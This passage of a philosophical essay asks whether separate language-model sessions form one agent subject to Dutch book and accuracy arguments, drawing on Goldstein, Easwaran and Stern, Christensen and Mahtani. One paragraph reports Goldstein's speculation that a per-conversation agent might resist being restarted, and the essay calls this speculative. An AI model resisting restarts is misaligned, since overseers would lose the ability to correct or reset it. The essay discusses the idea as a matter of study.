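In another respect, sessions are closer to each other than a person's successive selves are. They run on the same weights, so they could coordinate without communicating by following the same convention. Suppose the unrounded quotes are roughly normal with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and every session rounds its quote to the nearest multiple of 0.20. About 95% of sessions then quote 0.60, and two sessions agree about 91% of the time. But if the mean is 0.70, half the sessions round down to 0.60 and half round up to 0.80, so two sessions disagree by 0.20 half the time. A shared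 convention helps only when the model's typical answer isn't near a rounding boundary, whereas a record of earlier quotes works for any answer.

### An agent that lasts for one conversation

Goldstein distinguishes two possible agents. The agent of the model would have one set of beliefs and desires that guide its answers in every conversation. The agent of the context, or context agent, exists only within one conversation, and a single model could produce many of them. Goldstein's argument that a model's outputs will be incoherent counts against there being an agent of the model, since the argument relies on asking each question separately.

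Within a single conversation, the prompt includes the model's earlier answers. Suppose the model has given A a probability of 30% and B a probability of 40%, and A and B can't both happen. If the model is certain of the laws of probability, it must give "A or B" a probability of 70%. Goldstein argues that nothing in the architecture prevents a model from being consistent in this way. Actual models aren't always consistent, and the freight broker model went back on its own offers within a single negotiation.

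Goldstein compares a context agent with someone who practises resolute choice, which means sticking to a course set by earlier choices. Suppose a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so that someone could keep charging them a small fee to swap one option for another. A resolute chooser who has already taken A over B and B over C will keep A when offered C, despite preferring C. Goldstein leaves open whether the first choices gave this person coherent preferences, or whether their preferences are still incoherent and the early choices merely stop the later ones from taking effect.

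On either interpretation, the first few answers heavily constrain which later answers are coherent. Two conversations that begin with different answers can each be coherent, but a bettor can still profit from the difference between them. If the agents are context agents, they are in the same position as Christensen and his wife. Resolution can also preserve a mistake, because a model that opens with an unlucky draw has to keep fitting its later answers to that draw to stay coherent.

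Goldstein suggests that context agents might have very different preferences, because each conversation runs on the same weights but has no access to what the model said in the others. He concludes that a context agent might resist being restarted. This is speculative, but if he is right, two conversations could lack both the means to coordinate and the shared value that Easwaran and Stern's account requires. In a business, however, the operator usually gives every session the same instructions, and therefore the same task.

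### When the sessions share a bankroll

Christensen's critics pointed out that the couple in his example share a bank account. In a 2013 reply that Easwaran and Stern quote, Darrell Rowbottom says he talks to his wife before investing a significant amount of their money. He thinks a couple would be irrational to keep making bets that are sure to lose them joint money when they could easily prevent it by talking. Donald Gillies had argued in 1991 that groups sometimes have reason to make their members' credences agree.

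Easwaran and Stern think that whether the couple should agree about the chance of rain depends on what they are doing. In the car park, they can disagree because nothing they care about depends on their credences, unless a bookmaker is there to offer them bets. Inside the shop, they are buying one dinner. If she expects dry weather and buys strawberries and cheese for a picnic, while he expects rain and buys a roast to eat by the fire, they will waste money on a meal they don't eat. They should have settled on one credence, or perhaps bought a meal that suits either weather, such as pasta.

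Neither the shop example nor Easwaran and Stern's example of two politicians from the same party requires a bookmaker. Paul has a credence of 2/3 that the stock market will rise in March, and Mitch has a credence of 1/3. Paul takes an action that gains the party 1 point in the polls if the market rises and loses it 2 if the market falls. Mitch takes an action that gains the party 1 point if the market falls and loses it 2 if the market rises. Together, their actions lose the party 1 point either way. Paul and Mitch ought to coordinate, but the case would be different if they belonged to rival parties or if the law forbade them to discuss strategy.

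The best reason to treat a model's sessions as one agent is that they can be in Paul and Mitch's position. They may share an owner, a bankroll and a policy for setting quotes, with the owner bearing any combined loss. This reason doesn't require showing that the sessions share a mind.

A trading service might run all its sessions on the operator's account. In one session, the model buys a ticket that pays out if there is a strike from a warehouse owner for 0.60. In another, it sells an identical ticket to a shipping company for 0.50. The account loses 0.10 whether or not there is a strike. The two customers may never have heard of each other, and each may have made only one request.

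Both of Easwaran and Stern's conditions hold here. The operator wants all the sessions to make money for the same account, and can coordinate them with stored or averaged quotes. An operator who knows about the losses and does nothing is like a couple who keep betting against each other from a joint account. How much coordination is worthwhile depends on the circumstances, and Easwaran and Stern allow for this by treating both conditions as matters of degree. They say that a group that can't share information in time to be perfectly coherent should get as close as it can.

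Suppose a chatbot advises unrelated users about the same port. It tells a shipping company that the chance of a strike is 0.60, and the company pays 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if there is a strike. It tells a warehouse owner that the chance is 0.50, and the owner sells an identical ticket for 0.50. If there is a strike, the company gains 0.40 and the owner loses 0.50. If there isn't, the company loses 0.60 and the owner gains 0.50. Together they lose 0.10 either way, but neither is certain to lose, and nobody has to pay the combined loss.

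The users may still have a complaint, since at least one of them received an inaccurate probability. But the company has no reason to care whether its probability matches a stranger's. The mismatch does matter if the company and the warehouse have the same owner, or if one person asks twice and trades on both answers. Who bears the losses therefore matters more than the number of sessions.

### Bad prices and bad credences

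The trading service example shows that a system should coordinate its quotes if it pools its losses, but not that either session's credence was irrational. Suppose one trader at a bank has a credence of 0.60 that a strike will happen and another has 0.50. The bank could have both trade at 0.55 without asking either to change their mind. If it lets each trade at their own price and loses 0.10, the mistake is in how it manages its traders.

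Easwaran and Stern would resist separating prices from credences so neatly. Paul and Mitch can't foresee every choice they will face, so agreeing on a list of actions won't be enough. They need to agree on how large a possible gain has to be to justify a possible loss, which is what a credence provides. Easwaran and Stern consider calling these shared numbers "institutional credences", but doubt that they differ much from private ones. Even so, the bank's incoherence would be in its institutional credences, and each trader's private credences could still be a reasonable response to the evidence.

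Easwaran and Stern also have an argument that doesn't involve money. Suppose the chatbot's provider wants to maximize the total accuracy of the chatbot's answers. As in Joyce's accuracy argument, two quotes of 0.55 have a lower total squared error than quotes of 0.60 and 0.50, whether or not there is a strike. The provider therefore has a reason to make the sessions agree, even though their users bear no joint loss.

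This brings the argument closer to showing an epistemic fault, but the fault is still in the combined output. If expected squared error is calculated from the 0.60 session's probability, moving that session to 0.55 adds 0.0025 to its own error. The total still falls, because moving the 0.50 session up to 0.55 takes 0.0075 off the other error. A session would have reason to accept this trade-off only if it had the goal of improving the other's accuracy as well as its own. Easwaran and Stern accept that people often don't have that goal. They describe two rival fossil hunters who disagree about which end of a skeleton the head belongs on, each with 80% confidence. The pair would be more accurate in total at 50% each, but neither has to give up a reasonable opinion to improve a competitor's score.

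A critic who wants to show that one session's credence is irrational needs an argument about that session, not one that depends on a loss across separate sessions. Hedden's evidence rule could provide one, as could Meacham's rule that credences should come from a fixed ur-prior and the total evidence. If the evidence supports 0.60, a credence of 0.50 is wrong even if there is never another session. Christensen's account of ordinary Dutch books also applies when a model gives 0.60 to "strike" and 0.50 to "no strike" as its settled view in one conversation.

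In *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems*, Mahtani argues more generally that no theorem about guaranteed losses can justify a principle of rationality, because "guaranteed" has too many possible meanings. Her argument would undercut even the single-conversation Dutch book. "Guaranteed" might mean that the bets lose in every metaphysically possible world. George Orwell and Eric Blair were the same man, so on that reading anyone less than certain of this is open to a Dutch book, though hardly irrational. It might instead cover only worlds where the agent has its actual credences, which would count against Charlotte, the woman who wasn't sure of her own credence. Or it might mean that the bets lose however one interprets the words, as Mahtani had earlier proposed.

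Mahtani considers three ways to deal with the variety of readings. The first is to combine them, but nearly everyone is exploitable on some reading and probably nobody is exploitable on all of them. The second is to accept every reading and give "irrational" a different sense for each, but then the word would mean very little. The third is to choose the best reading. Mahtani thinks people choose by checking which reading condemns the agents they already consider irrational, so the theorem can't persuade anyone who disagrees about those agents.

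When a model redraws its probabilities each session, whether a bettor has a sure gain depends on whether the random draw is part of the agent or part of the world it is betting on. Suppose a bettor sells a strike ticket to one session at 0.60 and buys one from another at 0.50. If the draw is part of the agent, we hold those quotes fixed, and the bettor gains 0.10 in every possible world. If the draw is part of the world, we also count worlds where the sampling went differently, and the same plan loses 0.10 when the quotes are reversed. We can't settle which reading is right from the Dutch book. The owner of the trading account can ignore the question, because the account has lost 0.10 on either reading.

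Christensen's version of the argument is modest enough to avoid some of these objections. He claims only that the laws of probability fit well with our intuitions about which bets are fair and which sets of beliefs are defective, not that a Dutch book proves anyone irrational. Those intuitions are strong and widely shared when one person gives 0.60 to a strike and 0.50 to no strike at the same time. But people's intuitions differ about two sessions that have no access to each other's answers, largely over whether there is one agent or two.
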